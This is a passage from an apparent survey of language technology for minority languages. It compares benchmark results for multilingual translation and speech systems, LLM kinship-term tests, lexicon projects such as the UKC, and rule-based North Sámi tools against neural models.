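| GLM-5.1 | 73 | 77 | 67 | 72 | 0.07 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55 | 49 | 43 | 49 | 0.12 |
| Sarvam-M | 45 | 30 | 47 | 40 | 0.22 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31 | 42 | 31 | 35 | 0.18 |
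| Llama-3.3-70B | 39 | 0 | 35 | 24 | 0.87 |

Llama scored zero in Korean because it wrote its Korean messages in Latin letters, and the program accepted only terms in Korean script. Some of the words may have been correct, but a message in Latin letters would be of little use to most Korean relatives.

Two of the models also took a multiple-choice version of the test, in which they had to pick the right term from four. GPT-OSS-120B chose correctly in 91 per cent of cases but produced the right term in only 36 per cent of attempts at the same relationships. For Llama the figures were 78 and 24 per cent. The wrong options were seldom close alternatives, so a model could often have reached the answer by elimination. Multiple-choice tests could therefore make models look much better at producing the right term than a user would find them.

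In Hindi, the models scored an average of 43 percentage points higher on paternal relatives than on the corresponding maternal ones. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, addressed a maternal grandmother as *dadiji*, the word for a paternal one. The difference was only 3 points for GLM-5.1, and there was no consistent pattern in Korean. Relatives by marriage were especially hard. Overall, the five models found the right term for a husband's sister's husband in about 4 per cent of attempts.

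These scores are approximate because the program could reject a valid regional form, or accept a correct word that appeared in an explanation while the greeting used a wrong one. All five models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and the strongest commercial models may do better. The test still supports one of the critics' points, that many models struggle with local distinctions even in a language as large as Hindi and even when the prompt spells out the relationship. But the range from 24 to 72 per cent suggests that results depend heavily on the model, and that a model trained on examples can still do well.

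Pardasani and Singh also gave a smaller model access to a hand-built graph of kinship terms. The model then produced the right Hindi word for a father's elder brother and the right Korean word for a mother's mother, both of which it had missed without the graph. Pardasani and Singh acknowledge that two examples prove little, but the examples illustrate how a lexicon like the UKC could be used together with a language model.

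### Problems with the formula

A system that is equally bad in every language has a bias of zero. If Google Translate had done as badly in the other four languages as it did in Mongolian, its bias would have fallen from 0.49 to zero. An improvement can also raise the bias. If all the Russian mistakes disappeared and the distances for the other four languages halved, speakers of all five languages would get better translations, but the bias would rise to 0.70.

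The measured bias also depends on which languages are tested. Without Russian and Japanese, Google Translate's bias would be 0.11, because it did almost equally badly in the other three.

The measured bias also depends on whether researchers count successes or failures. In the table of kinship results, GLM-5.1 has a lower bias than GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.07 against 0.18. Using the failure rate instead reverses the order, giving 0.19 for GLM-5.1 and 0.09 for GPT-OSS-120B. The answers and the standard deviation stay the same, but the mean changes.

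Bella and colleagues describe the measure as independent of the performance metric. Dividing by the mean removes the units, but it can't make a count of errors comparable with a count of correct answers. Google Translate's 0.49 comes from distances, where lower is better, and PaLM-2's 0.05 comes from accuracy, so the difference doesn't mean that Google Translate was ten times as biased. For most purposes, the separate scores for each language are more useful than the single number.

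### What the lexicon contains

The UKC's contents are uneven across languages, even if its structure is even-handed. Only 7 per cent of its lexicons, covering about 150 languages, have more than 1,000 words, while those of the major European languages have more than 50,000. Its original hierarchy of concepts also came from Princeton WordNet. Bella and colleagues acknowledge that it still reflects an English-speaking view of the world, and say that their recent projects aim to correct this.

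The lexicon listed roughly 39,000 gaps in early 2024, of which about 38,000 concerned family relationships. Gaps for food, colours or school systems were therefore rare, although the group also names these as areas where languages differ. The lexicon's design can accommodate the Swahili gap at "rice" and thousands like it, but somebody has to find and enter them.

The kinship gaps came mainly from published research. Khishigsuren and colleagues began with a survey by the anthropologist George Murdock, which classifies languages by the distinctions they make among relatives. It records, for example, that Javanese has separate terms for an elder brother, an elder sister and a younger sibling. A program can infer from this that Javanese has no general word for "sister", even though the survey data don't include the Javanese words. For other languages, the team extracted kinship terms from Wiktionary,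 a volunteer-written online dictionary, and applied rules to infer the gaps.

Speakers of ten languages checked the material, and in the eight languages with enough data for the rules to work, 99.7 per cent of the inferred gaps were correct. One of the few mistakes was a gap recorded for Hungarian *nagyszülő*, "grandparent", because Wiktionary lacked the word.

But the resulting data contain kinship words from only 168 of the 699 languages. For more than 500 languages, they list only the family concepts that have no word, not the words that exist. That could help a researcher predict translation errors, but it would be little use to someone compiling a school dictionary.

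A word can also belong to more than one of the database's categories. According to Te Aka Māori Dictionary, *teina* can mean a younger sibling of the same sex or a cousin from a junior branch of the family, and *tuakana* can mean an elder sibling of the same sex or a cousin from a senior branch. The kinship data put siblings and cousins in separate groups, so an editor would have to enter *teina* twice or create a concept that covers both. A Māori speaker could best decide which option is closer to how people use the word.

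### How LiveLanguage works with communities

Bella and colleagues set out a method in six steps and illustrate it with a project on minority languages in the Italian Alps:

1. A local institution specifies the project, with advice from LiveLanguage. It starts with the goal and then chooses the languages, subjects, people and tools. In the Alpine example, the goal is to teach local languages to children, so the project concentrates on basic vocabulary in languages such as Ladin, Friulian, Mòcheno and Cimbrian.
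2. LiveLanguage provides software if the institution wants it. The Alpine team would receive a database containing the German lexicon and the incomplete lexicons that already exist for three local languages.
3. Local people create the resource. Teachers, students and enthusiasts would do most of the Alpine work, while local language centres recruited and managed them and a university oversaw the whole project.
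4. The institution publishes and uses the results. It owns them, so it also decides who else may use them.
5. If it wishes, it shares the lexicon with LiveLanguage, which connects it to other languages through the UKC.
6. The institution and LiveLanguage can then make the lexicon available worldwide.

Starting with goals makes sense, because a children's vocabulary and a record of local cooking require different words. Making it optional to share the result also gives the institution some power over its partner. Starting from the German lexicon is riskier, because editors may supply a Ladin equivalent for each German word and overlook Ladin words that have no German equivalent. Bella and colleagues warn that systems built around a hub can favour the hub's language, and they rely on good design to prevent this.

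The Scottish Gaelic lexicon shows how this can happen. Bella, McNeill and colleagues (2020) describe in *A Major Wordnet for a Minority Language* how they built it for a language with fewer than 60,000 speakers. The team selected parts of Princeton WordNet, favouring everyday nouns and verbs, and passed them to Rody Gorman, a professional Gaelic translator and poet. He could skip terms he found too technical, and had to identify English meanings that had no Gaelic word. A different language expert checked some of his work. The team then merged the translations with an existing Gaelic wordnet derived from Wiktionary, creating a resource with more than 15,000 word senses.

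Gorman considered 10,583 word senses. He translated 6,576 of them with existing Gaelic words, marked 733 as gaps and skipped 881 as too specialised. He coined new words for the other 2,393, mostly by translating the English literally or by adding a Gaelic prefix or suffix to an existing word. These new words make up more than a quarter of his translations.

A minority language may need new terms if people want to discuss modern life in it, and the team argues that a shortage of such terms discourages potential speakers. But speakers have to adopt a word before it becomes part of the language, and the team reports no test of whether they had. The kinship study used a stricter standard and excluded words that ordinary people don't know, such as English *nibling* for a niece or nephew. By that standard, all 2,393 new words would be gaps.

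Translating the English WordNet immediately linked Gaelic to the other languages in the database, but the team said they expected this method to leave out words specific to Gaelic culture. The lexicon records more than 600 English meanings that Gaelic lacks and only 73 Gaelic words that English lacks. Giunchiglia and colleagues cite *onfhadh*, the raging sound of the sea, as a word such a method could miss.

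It is harder to establish how far LiveLanguage involves communities. Bella and colleagues call it "language-community-driven" and argue that technology can do justice to linguistic diversity only through rigorous co-design. But in the same year, the same four researchers gave a more modest account in *Layers of technology in pluriversal design* (Koch, Bella and colleagues, 2024), where they write that the project's activities "are not the result of co-design approaches to pluriversality". They use "pluriversality" to mean making room for many ways of understanding the world. They trace the project to a Western debate, dissatisfaction with AI translation and an appreciation of cultural diversity.

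Koch and colleagues divide language technology into five layers:

- data models and algorithms
- language data and language models
- legal and ethical norms
- the political economy, including who pays for the technology and who owns it
- the settings in which people use it

In the layers of data models and language data, they credit LiveLanguage's progress to technical experts who valued diversity. Co-design had "yet to be applied" in the layers of norms and use. In the political economy, they say the project tries to work with and for language communities, but that states and large companies dominate and co-design can have only an indirect influence.

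The two accounts are compatible if the six steps are mainly a plan for how projects should run. Communities may well have had more influence in some projects than in others. But Koch and colleagues had not yet tried co-design in the layer where people use the technology, which is where one would expect to learn whether a lexicon suits local needs. The existing UKC is therefore poor evidence for the benefits of co-design, however good its structure may be. Its partners have also come largely from universities. Koch and colleagues say that LiveLanguage started with communities "at the university level" and aims to develop applications for people outside academia.

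## Benchmark results for systems that cover hundreds of languages

The evidence on LiveLanguage mostly concerns the design of its database. Developers of large trained systems publish benchmark scores, which measure a system's output on a fixed set of sentences or recordings. Much of the argument for scaling relies on these scores.

### The case for scaling

Few languages will ever have their own team of linguists and engineers. A general method spreads the cost of engineering over hundreds of languages, including many that no company would pay to support individually. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta's speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages and argues that leaving a language out is also a decision with consequences. Recordings of its stories and speeches stay unsearchable, and younger speakers may shift towards languages that their phones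 support.

Small languages can also benefit from what a model has learned in other languages. Keren and colleagues trained small speech recognisers for 11 languages, one language at a time, using between five and ten hours of transcribed speech for each. Some recognisers started from a model trained only on untranscribed speech, and others from a model that had already learned to transcribe more than 1,600 languages. Starting from the transcribing model led to fewer errors in ten of the 11 languages, with a sixth of the training steps. In Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language of eastern Germany, it reduced the share of characters the recogniser got wrong from 7.2 to 2.9 per cent. The result reversed in models ten times as large, but small models matter because they can run on cheap devices.

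Communities can also build on these large systems. Meta released its translation model and its speech recogniser openly (the translation model for non-commercial use only), so a community can adapt one of them instead of starting from nothing.

### No Language Left Behind

Meta's 2022 translation model is no longer current, but later systems are built in much the same way. *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team searched the web for matching sentences and found more than 1.1 billion new pairs for 148 languages. Together with artificial pairs from back-translation, these raised the score for translating the smallest languages, those with fewer than 100,000 sentence pairs in total, into English by 12.5 chrF++ points.

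One model then learned all the languages. Some of its layers contained many small networks, called experts, and a routing program sent each piece of a word to two of them. In the last layers, unrelated languages mostly used different experts and related languages used similar ones. This pattern emerged in training, without the developers assigning languages to experts. It complicates the premise that a method can cover hundreds of languages only by leaving out what is particular to each, because a general method can learn some differences if the training text contains them.

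The model tended to memorise the few sentences available in the smallest languages, so the team added these languages late in training so that it trained on them fewer times.

To test the model, the team commissioned FLORES-200, a set of 3,001 English sentences with professional translations into more than 200 languages. The sentences came in roughly equal parts from three Wikimedia projects: a news site, a collection of children's books and a travel guide. Independent reviewers checked a fifth of the translations in each language, which had to score at least 90 out of 100. Each language took 119 days on average.

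Meta's main result was a 44 per cent improvement in BLEU over the best previous system, Microsoft's DeltaLM. The comparison used a variant of BLEU that counts pieces of words. It covered the 101 languages in an older version of the test, but not the hundred or so that Meta had added.

| Direction of translation | DeltaLM | Meta's 2022 model | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| From English | 26.6 | 34.0 | 28% |
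| Into English | 33.2 | 41.2 | 24% |
| Between two other languages | 16.4 | 23.7 | 45% |
| All directions | 16.7 | 24.0 | 44% |

About 98 per cent of the translation directions are between two languages other than English, such as Swahili and Tamil, so they almost entirely determine the average. The gain was smaller but still substantial for translation to or from English.

In a training experiment on all the languages, the model scored 61.4 chrF++ when translating into English from languages with plenty of parallel text and 56.4 from those with the least. This five-point gap is small enough to be strong evidence for transfer. When translating from English, the model scored 52.9 and 41.2, respectively. Scores in different output languages aren't strictly comparable, but the larger drop fits the general finding that models handle input in small languages better than they produce output in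 them.

### Speech recognition for 1,600 languages

Meta's speech recogniser applies a similar strategy to sound. The developers first trained a program on 4.3 million hours of untranscribed speech, hiding short stretches of each recording and having the program pick the missing sound from 101 candidates. This taught it to tell speech sounds apart. They then added a component that writes letters and trained the whole system on recordings with transcripts.

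Keren and colleagues report character error rates, which work like word error rates but count letters. Among languages with at least ten hours of transcribed speech, 1,077 of 1,130 had an error rate below 10 per cent. Among those with less than ten hours, only 195 of 546 did, and the average error rate was 18 per cent. On a test of 81 languages, the system beat Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, in 65. Its average error rate on the test was 5.6 per cent, compared with 22.6 per cent for Whisper, although much of that difference comes from a group of languages that Whisper barely handles.

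For many of the smallest languages, Meta had to commission recordings. It aimed for ten hours from ten native speakers in each language, and the training data eventually included 3,350 hours of these recordings in 348 languages. Local organisations recruited and paid the speakers, who answered questions such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many casual acquaintances. Speakers could skip questions or go off topic.

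Checking the recordings was difficult. Meta asked a second supplier to examine samples from 206 languages, and the supplier found wrong language labels in 20 of them.

Meta also supported projects that others ran, including African Next Voices, which organisations in Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria lead, and Common Voice, Mozilla's volunteer recording project. Some of these projects may give communities considerable control. The commissioned recordings, though, fit Level 2 on the scale that Olewale and colleagues use, because speakers supplied data for a system that Meta had planned. Meta published the recordings for anyone to use, so the speakers don't have the control that Te Hiku Media has over who uses its Māori recordings. Keren and colleagues acknowledge that payment may pressure people to take part, though they saw no sign of this, and that others could use the recogniser for surveillance.

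### Adding a language from a few examples

A speech recogniser normally supports a fixed list of languages, and experts with powerful computers must train it further to add one. Meta built a version that can transcribe a new language without further training. A speaker supplies up to ten short recordings with transcripts, which the program uses as a guide. Meta trained it to do this by giving it several recordings with transcripts in one language, then having it transcribe another recording in the same language, and repeating the exercise in many languages.

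German shows how the examples help. Meta left German out of the training, and one version without examples wrote *was kommt als nächstes* ("what comes next") as *vas komt als nekstes*, which records the sounds fairly well but misspells the words. With examples, the program came within one letter of the correct spelling.

Across 32 languages left out in this way, the version with ten examples got 14.4 per cent of characters wrong, compared with 26.3 per cent for the best version without examples. Error rates would probably be higher for small languages, because half of the 32 were well-resourced languages like German, whose close relatives were likely to be in the training data. For the new languages that Meta and its partners recorded, the ordinary recogniser got an average of 22.6 per cent of characters wrong even after training on those recordings, and the version with ten examples is unlikely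 to do better.

If a language has a few hours of transcribed speech, another option is to tune a small model to that language. The table shows character error rates for the African, South Asian and Indigenous American languages in the 11-language experiment. The general recogniser is about 24 times as large as the tuned models.

| Language | Main country | Hours of training speech | General recogniser | Small tuned recogniser |
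|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eloyi | Nigeria | 7.6 | 38.9% | 32.5% |
| Nigerian Fulfulde | Nigeria | 6.5 | 26.8% | 16.4% |
| Igo | Togo | 7.2 | 24.3% | 18.8% |
| Aja | Benin | 9.5 | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Dhivehi | Maldives | 7.6 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Puno Quechua | Peru | 9.9 | 1.3% | 1.7% |

The tuned models did clearly better in the three hardest languages and about as well in the rest. They started from a model that covers 1,600 languages, so scaling partly explains the result, but tuning for a single language made up for a much smaller model size. The tuning took an hour on 32 specialised processors, which few communities own.

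### Later systems and the gap to English

Alastruey and colleagues report that Meta's 2026 translation system gives better than trivial results when translating from 1,600 languages and into about 1,200. They estimate that their work raises the number of languages that models understand "sufficiently well" from about 200 to more than 400, which leaves roughly three-quarters of the 1,600 below that standard. They also describe the problem of understanding all 1,600 as close to solved, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate.

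Versions of the system with 1 to 8 billion parameters matched or beat a general-purpose language model with 70 billion. Alastruey and colleagues suggest that specialising a model in translation, though not in any one language, may produce good translations more reliably than making the model larger. The result still undermines the idea that speakers of small languages only have to wait for bigger general models.

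General-purpose models have also done worse in African languages than their reputation in English suggests. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (Marivate, 2026) cites an average of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o across the 64 African languages in AfroBench, a collection of tests. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and has since replaced it several times, so the score is a baseline for measuring progress and weak evidence about the best current models. The 64 languages are also among the better resourced of the more than 2,000 spoken in Africa.

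In *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026) digitised a 1966 dictionary of the dialect of Mainz, a city in western Germany, and asked 12 open models to define its words. The best model, Llama-3.3, defined 6.3 per cent of the dialect words correctly, compared with 91.7 per cent of the words in an English test. When the models were given a meaning and had to produce the dialect word, none got more than 1.5 per cent right.

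The test was harsh because the words appeared without context and came from a dialect dictionary, which tends to include unusual ones. Llama-3.3 also graded the definitions, including its own, though a manual check of 100 grades found few mistakes. Results for a German dialect can't be generalized to languages in Africa or the Americas, but they do show how little local vocabulary a model may learn even when it is trained on vast amounts of text in the closely related standard language.

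In speech recognition, coverage has grown much faster than accuracy, so whether the gap is closing quickly depends on which is measured. Google's 2023 system had an average character error rate of 6.5 per cent on a test of 102 languages, and Meta's 2025 system reached 6.1 per cent. Over the same period, the number of languages that the largest systems could transcribe rose from about 1,100 to more than 1,600. Speakers of languages that previously had no recogniser gained the most.

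### What the tests leave out

Most of the sentences in FLORES-200 were first written in English. A system can therefore score well without ever translating a sentence originally written in Swahili or Quechua about something English speakers seldom discuss. Even when the test is translation into English, the source text has itself been translated from English, which probably makes the test easier. And where the English says only "brother", a system translating into Hungarian scores higher if it makes the same guess as the human translator about whether he is elder or younger.

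Meta's newer test collection, BOUQuET, partly addresses this criticism. Its creators wrote the original texts in several languages, and it covers 275. The 2026 system covers many more languages, and the team used the Bible to test translation from English into 1,560 of them. The Bible is also the main source of parallel text for many small languages, so a good score may mean that a system has learned to write little besides scripture.

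For the 2022 model, Costa-jussà and colleagues left out many languages that are mainly spoken. They also excluded languages with extremely few speakers, because they had no plan for finding out what those communities needed or what harm the system might do. That was a responsible decision, but it means the average score omits these languages and reflects those for which translation was most feasible.

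Averages can also hide the worst results. Meta's speech recogniser had an average character error rate of 7.1 per cent over 1,570 languages, but 333 of them were above 10 per cent. The Atlantic-Congo languages of Africa averaged 9.3 per cent, and 109 of the 389 were above 10 per cent. A developer can lower such an average by improving recognition of languages that already work, without helping speakers of those 109.

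Scores also depend on the kind of recording. More than 1,000 languages in Meta's speech data come from a collection of mostly religious readings, with good sound and only a few speakers per language. Keren and colleagues warn against comparing scores on these readings with scores on everyday speech. Their experiment with new recordings of spontaneous, often noisy speech shows why. The recordings included 13 languages that already appeared in the other training data, so a developer could have truthfully listed all 13 as supported before training on the new recordings. For these languages, a model trained without the new recordings got 39.5 per cent of characters wrong on them, while one trained with them got 11.5 per cent wrong.

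### How far a score indicates usefulness

Keren and colleagues treat a 10 per cent character error rate as a rough mark of acceptable quality. If errors fell at random, a five-letter word would have a 41 per cent chance of containing at least one. Real errors cluster, so fewer words would be affected, but a reader would still notice many. Such a transcript could help somebody find a story in an archive, because the important words probably recur and a listener can check the recording, but it would be a poor basis for a medical record. Keren and colleagues report that health workers in Nigeria are using Meta's system to transcribe Hausa in community clinics. They describe the hoped-for improvement in care but don't measure it.

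A recogniser that gets four characters in ten wrong is close to useless for almost any purpose. A good score is harder to interpret. It shows that the output resembles what a person wrote for the same material, and it is reasonable evidence that one system beats another on that kind of material. To find out whether the tool helps, researchers would have to watch speakers use it for something they want to do. The scores also don't show whether hand-built tools serve people better, since these tests compared trained systems only with one another.

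### The shortage of people who can judge

Better tests require people who know the language well, and Marivate, a computer scientist at the University of Pretoria, argues that there are too few of them. In what he calls the annotation scarcity paradox, developers can extend models to more languages much faster than communities can supply people to check the results. Automatic scores were a rough substitute for human checks when systems produced translations or labels. But a chatbot's answer has no single correct version, so judging whether it is accurate, natural and culturally appropriate takes more than being able to read the language. Projects often pay qualified evaluators badly or not at all.

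Marivate supports the argument with counts of the languages that benchmarks cover. In Africa, fewer than 80 of 2,144 languages appear in any language-technology benchmark. One large Southeast Asian collection covers 36 of about 1,300 indigenous languages, a South Asian benchmark covers 29 of roughly 800, and benchmarks for the Indigenous languages of the Americas cover fewer than 25 of over 1,000.

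He also says that at least 150 African languages have speech recognition, citing the paper on Meta's recogniser. That figure is far too low, because Meta's results include 389 Atlantic-Congo languages alone. The correct number strengthens his case, since it widens the gap between what systems claim to cover and what independent benchmarks test.

The counts don't prove that a shortage of people is the cause. Benchmarks also cost money, and Marivate, who takes part in African language research himself, reviews the field selectively and doesn't estimate how many qualified evaluators exist. Meta's experience does support him, however. For many languages in FLORES-200, the company struggled to find reviewers with a translation degree and five years' experience, and sometimes accepted people with other language degrees or long commercial practice. Other researchers still had to correct the test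 set for four African languages later. Qualified evaluators may also disagree. Costa-jussà and colleagues note that agreement between translation evaluators is often only about halfway between chance and perfect.

One response is to have an AI model judge the translations. Meta's 2026 project includes a program that rates translations from more than 1,600 languages without comparing them to a human translation. Meta can check such programs against the project's human ratings, but these cover only 161 language pairs. Marivate objects that an AI judge has the same gaps as the models it evaluates, and these gaps are largest where human judges are hardest to find.

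Choosing test questions carefully could save evaluators time. If every model answers a question correctly, or every model fails it, grading the answers doesn't show which model is better. Statistical methods can identify the questions that best separate the models, so evaluators have fewer answers to grade. But people must grade a fair number of answers before these methods can work, which is an obstacle for the smallest languages.

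Marivate would prefer that researchers build one carefully checked, community-owned dataset for a local need before competing for a place on a global leaderboard. Such datasets would make better tests, but building them requires the same few people who can judge a chatbot's output in languages such as Fulfulde. Dictionary projects would want to recruit these people too, so the shortage also slows work on hand-built resources.

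### An index of readiness

With so few people available, it matters which languages developers work on next. Occhini and colleagues created an index, EQUATE, to help them choose. It rates how feasible it is to develop AI for each of 6,003 languages, using 29 features that cover existing AI resources (such as datasets), digital infrastructure (such as internet access), and social and economic conditions (such as education).

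Two panels of 30 experts ranked the features, and the rankings determined their weights. Occhini and colleagues convert each measured feature to a scale from 0.01 to 1 and combine the features into a score for each group. They then multiply the three group scores and take the cube root:

*readiness = (AI resources × infrastructure × social conditions)^(1/3)*

The final step lowers the result if a language lacks certain yes-or-no features, such as a Bible translation. Multiplying the group scores means that strength in one area can't fully make up for weakness in another. A language with group scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 would get 0.43 before any deduction, compared with 0.63 from an ordinary average.

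The index identifies 597 languages, mostly in Africa and Asia, that seem ready for AI but have fewer than three tools or models. This challenges the assumption that small languages lack technology because nothing can be built for them. But the method favours languages that developers have already noticed, because existing datasets raise the score. Users can get round this by looking at the three groups separately. Moroccan Arabic, for example, has a small digital footprint, but Occhini and colleagues find that its speakers have the infrastructure and social conditions that AI requires.

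In the same project, Occhini and colleagues argue that the divide between languages is growing. English gained as many as 50,000 models on Hugging Face in one year, while poorly served languages such as Kwangali, in Namibia, gained about four. They recognise, though, that another English model adds little to what English speakers can already do. A first working model for Kwangali could matter much more, so model counts exaggerate how quickly the practical gap is growing.

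Occhini and colleagues measure how unevenly AI models are distributed across languages, on a scale where 0 means that every language has the same number of models and 1 means that a single language has them all. The distribution scores 0.91 with multilingual models and 0.97 without them. Multilingual models therefore make the distribution slightly more even, though the scores may overstate the improvement because developers may list languages that their models handle badly. A high readiness score also doesn't mean that speakers want AI in their language. Occhini and colleagues say that developers can find that out only by working directly with speakers.

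## Tests of hand-written rules and dictionaries against trained models

Some of the most direct comparisons of hand-written and trained systems on the same task concern North Sámi, which has between 20,000 and 30,000 speakers in northern Norway, Sweden and Finland. Linguists and programmers at UiT The Arctic University of Norway have been writing rules and dictionaries for the Sámi languages for about two decades. Their software framework, GiellaLT, now holds material for more than 130 languages, most of them small.

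The same group ran the grammar-checking tests described below, so it was judging its own product. The tests compare methods, but they don't show whether co-design helps, because in most of them one university team built both systems.

### Taking a word apart

A morphological analyser is a program that splits a word into its stem and endings and labels each part. In *Rules Ruling Neural Networks*, Wiechetek, Pirinen and colleagues (2021) give the example of *boazodoalloguovlu*, North Sámi for "reindeer herding area". It joins *boazu* (reindeer), *doallu* (industry) and *guovlu* (area).

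GiellaLT's analysers are finite-state, which means that the software turns a dictionary and a set of rules into a network of fixed points, called states, with arrows between them. Each arrow carries a letter for the program to read and a letter or label for it to write. In simplified form, the program handles the reindeer word like this:

1. It reads *boazo*. The dictionary form ends in *u*, but the network allows an *o* there inside a compound, so the program writes *boazu*.
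2. At the end of a noun, an arrow leads back to the start of the noun list. The program follows it and marks a compound boundary.
3. It reads *doallo*, writes *doallu* and marks another boundary.
4. It reads *guovlu*, finds no further ending and labels the whole word a singular noun in its basic form.

A spelling checker flags a word if no path through the network matches it. The network also runs in reverse, producing a word from a stem and labels. The University of Alberta's online Plains Cree dictionary, itwêwina, uses this kind of analyser so that a reader can type an inflected verb and find the entry for its stem.

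Rules also give developers close control over dialects. In Kven, a minority language of northern Norway, one form of *syksy*, "autumn", is *syksyä* in the Varanki dialect and *syksyy* in the Porsanki dialect. Pirinen, Trosterud and Rueter (2025) explain in *Language technology for the minority Finnic languages* that the developers keep both endings in one file, tag them by dialect and compile a separate analyser for each dialect. A trained model could learn both forms from text, but it would probably need text sorted by dialect to keep them apart.

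Hand-written analysers for five minority languages related to Finnish recognised between 87 and 92 per cent of the words in ordinary text, where a word counted as recognised if it received any analysis, even a wrong one. A spelling checker with 90 per cent coverage would flag one word in ten, including many correctly spelled words. Pirinen and colleagues say that reaching about 98 per cent would take native speakers who know the written standard, because published grammars describe the main patterns and leave out much of the rest.

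For spelling, the evidence against trained systems consists mostly of examples. Pirinen and Wiechetek (2025), in *Exploring Limitations and Risks of LLM-Based Grammatical Error Correction for Indigenous Languages*, report that Google's Finnish phone keyboard rejected *ovikoodit*, "door codes", and suggested replacing "about our kisses" with "about our knives". They consider this a step back from older rule-based checkers. A lack of data is unlikely to explain the errors, since plenty of Finnish text is available. However, two examples are too few to show how often either kind of checker makes mistakes.

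### Three tests of grammar checking

GramDivvun is the group's rule-based grammar checker. According to Divvun's *Sámi language technology*, it works in Microsoft Word and Google Docs and supports five Sámi languages. The tests measure precision, the share of a checker's corrections that are right, and recall, the share of real errors that it finds and corrects. The developers care more about precision, because in their experience writers stop using a checker that keeps marking correct sentences as wrong.

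| Errors tested in North Sámi | GramDivvun precision | GramDivvun recall | Trained model precision | Trained model recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split compounds (2021) | 81% | 61% | 79% | 98% |
| Subject and verb that don't agree (2022) | 79% | 44% | 27% | 8% |
| Several types, against ChatGPT (2025) | 58% | 60% | 17% | 13% |

The trained model, a small neural network that rewrites text letter by letter, found more wrongly split compounds than GramDivvun, which uses hand-written rules and a dictionary. North Sámi writers often split compounds, for example by writing *boazodoallu guovlu* as two words. GramDivvun treats any pair of words that could form a compound as an error, unless its dictionary lists the phrase or a rule about the surrounding grammar excludes it. Of 140 real errors, the neural network missed about three and GramDivvun missed about 55, mostly because the words weren't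 in its dictionary.

The margin is uncertain because the neural network's scores are identical to figures that Wiechetek and colleagues give elsewhere for whole sentences, although they say this comparison counts individual errors. The two systems may have been scored in slightly different ways. GramDivvun's false alarms often proposed a spelling that was also correct, such as adding a hyphen to the name of the Riddu Riđđu festival. The neural network's false alarms included changing "km²" to "kmy" and sometimes repeating a syllable over and over inside a word.

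The neural network's training data also depended on the rules. There were too few sentences with marked errors to learn from, so the team made some. GramDivvun discarded sentences that might already contain a compound error, and the analyser found compounds in the remaining text and split them. This produced 43,658 training sentences. The rules were themselves fitted to the sentences their writers had worked with. On those sentences, GramDivvun had a precision of 95 per cent and a recall of 86 per cent, well above its results on new text.

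Making artificial errors was much harder in the group's next experiment, which tested agreement between subjects and verbs (Wiechetek, Pirinen and colleagues, 2022). The paper's title, *Mii eai leat gal vuollánan*, means "We haven't given up" and contains a deliberate agreement error. To check agreement, a program has to find the subject, which may be several words from the verb or look like something else. In the Sámi for "We Sámi also want to be heard", the verb has to match "we", even though a plural noun stands closer to it.

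The team created errors by replacing correct verbs with other forms. But North Sámi allows a sentence to omit its subject, so a changed verb often produces another correct sentence. GramDivvun found no error in 86 per cent of the altered sentences in one batch and 94 per cent in another. The team kept only the sentences that GramDivvun flagged, which improved the trained model but limited it to learning errors that the rules could already detect. In a 406,000-word collection with real errors marked by hand, GramDivvun found more than five times as large a share of the errors as the trained model did.

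That comparison may have given GramDivvun another advantage. The test collection included publicly available texts, and the group had used texts from the same source when writing and testing rules for compounds. The neural network also learned only from the artificial errors, whereas many newer models first train on large amounts of text in other languages.

Wiechetek and colleagues ran the experiment partly to challenge the idea that machine learning takes less work than writing rules. They point out that somebody has to prepare the data, and that marking errors in their collection was spread over about 15 years. They don't report the total hours for either method, so the paper doesn't establish which takes less work.

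For the third test, Pirinen and Wiechetek gave ChatGPT 101 North Sámi sentences, with instructions in English. In a sentence about consultants dealing with manuscripts, ChatGPT changed "manuscripts" to "children" and left the agreement error uncorrected. GramDivvun also missed the error but didn't introduce a new one, though in another sentence it wrongly changed the name Hijiri to Hiiri. ChatGPT's explanations sometimes contradicted its corrections, which would especially confuse someone learning to write the language.

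This is good evidence against using the ChatGPT of early 2025 to check North Sámi. But OpenAI has since replaced its models several times, and the test didn't give ChatGPT any sample corrections or a dictionary. Pirinen and Wiechetek suggest a better arrangement, in which a language model uses the hand-written analyser the way it might use a calculator.

### Translation with Apertium

Apertium is a free platform for translating by rules. Pirinen and Wiechetek (2022), in *Building an Extremely Low Resource Language to High Resource Language Machine Translation*, use the North Sámi question *Boadát go dál?*, "Are you coming now?". An analyser identifies *boadát* as the verb "come" with the subject "you" built in. A bilingual dictionary supplies the German verb, and grammar rules add the pronoun *du*, which German requires, and replace the Sámi question word *go* with a change in word order.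 A generator then produces *Kommst du jetzt?*

Pirinen and Wiechetek built a North Sámi–German translation system in about 100 hours, writing 4,340 dictionary pairs and 17 grammar rules. They could work this quickly because analysers for both languages already existed, with about 155,000 entries for North Sámi and 100,000 for German. A German speaker who corrected a sample of the translations had to make about 77 changes for every 100 words, although some of these only fixed wrong articles or endings. Pirinen and Wiechetek think the output conveys the gist, but they didn't test this on readers. They didn't train a model for comparison because they judged that there was too little translated text.

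The researchers deliberately concentrated on translating out of Sámi, because a system that writes poor Sámi could fill the web with it. In a small language, there might soon be more machine-written text than text written by people. Translating Sámi into German helps outsiders read it without adding poor Sámi to the web.

*Boosting Neural Machine Translation from Finnish to Northern Sámi with Rule-Based Backtranslation* (Aulamo, Virpioja and colleagues, 2021) compares a neural model trained on 25,106 sentence pairs with Apertium, a rule-based system. On 2,000 sentences from the same collection as the training data, the neural model scored 19.4 BLEU when translating into Finnish, and Apertium scored 12.3. On 151 sentences from two news articles, the neural model scored 4.5 and Apertium scored 10.0. The neural model had learned the kind of text in its collection and translated other text poorly,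 whereas Apertium's rules worked about equally well on both.

The team then used each system for back-translation. Each turned more than 460,000 untranslated Sámi sentences into Finnish to help train a new Finnish-to-Sámi model.

| Training data for Finnish to North Sámi | BLEU, familiar text | BLEU, news |
|---|---|---|
| Human translations only | 18.9 | 4.3 |
| With pairs made by the neural model | 34.0 | 9.8 |
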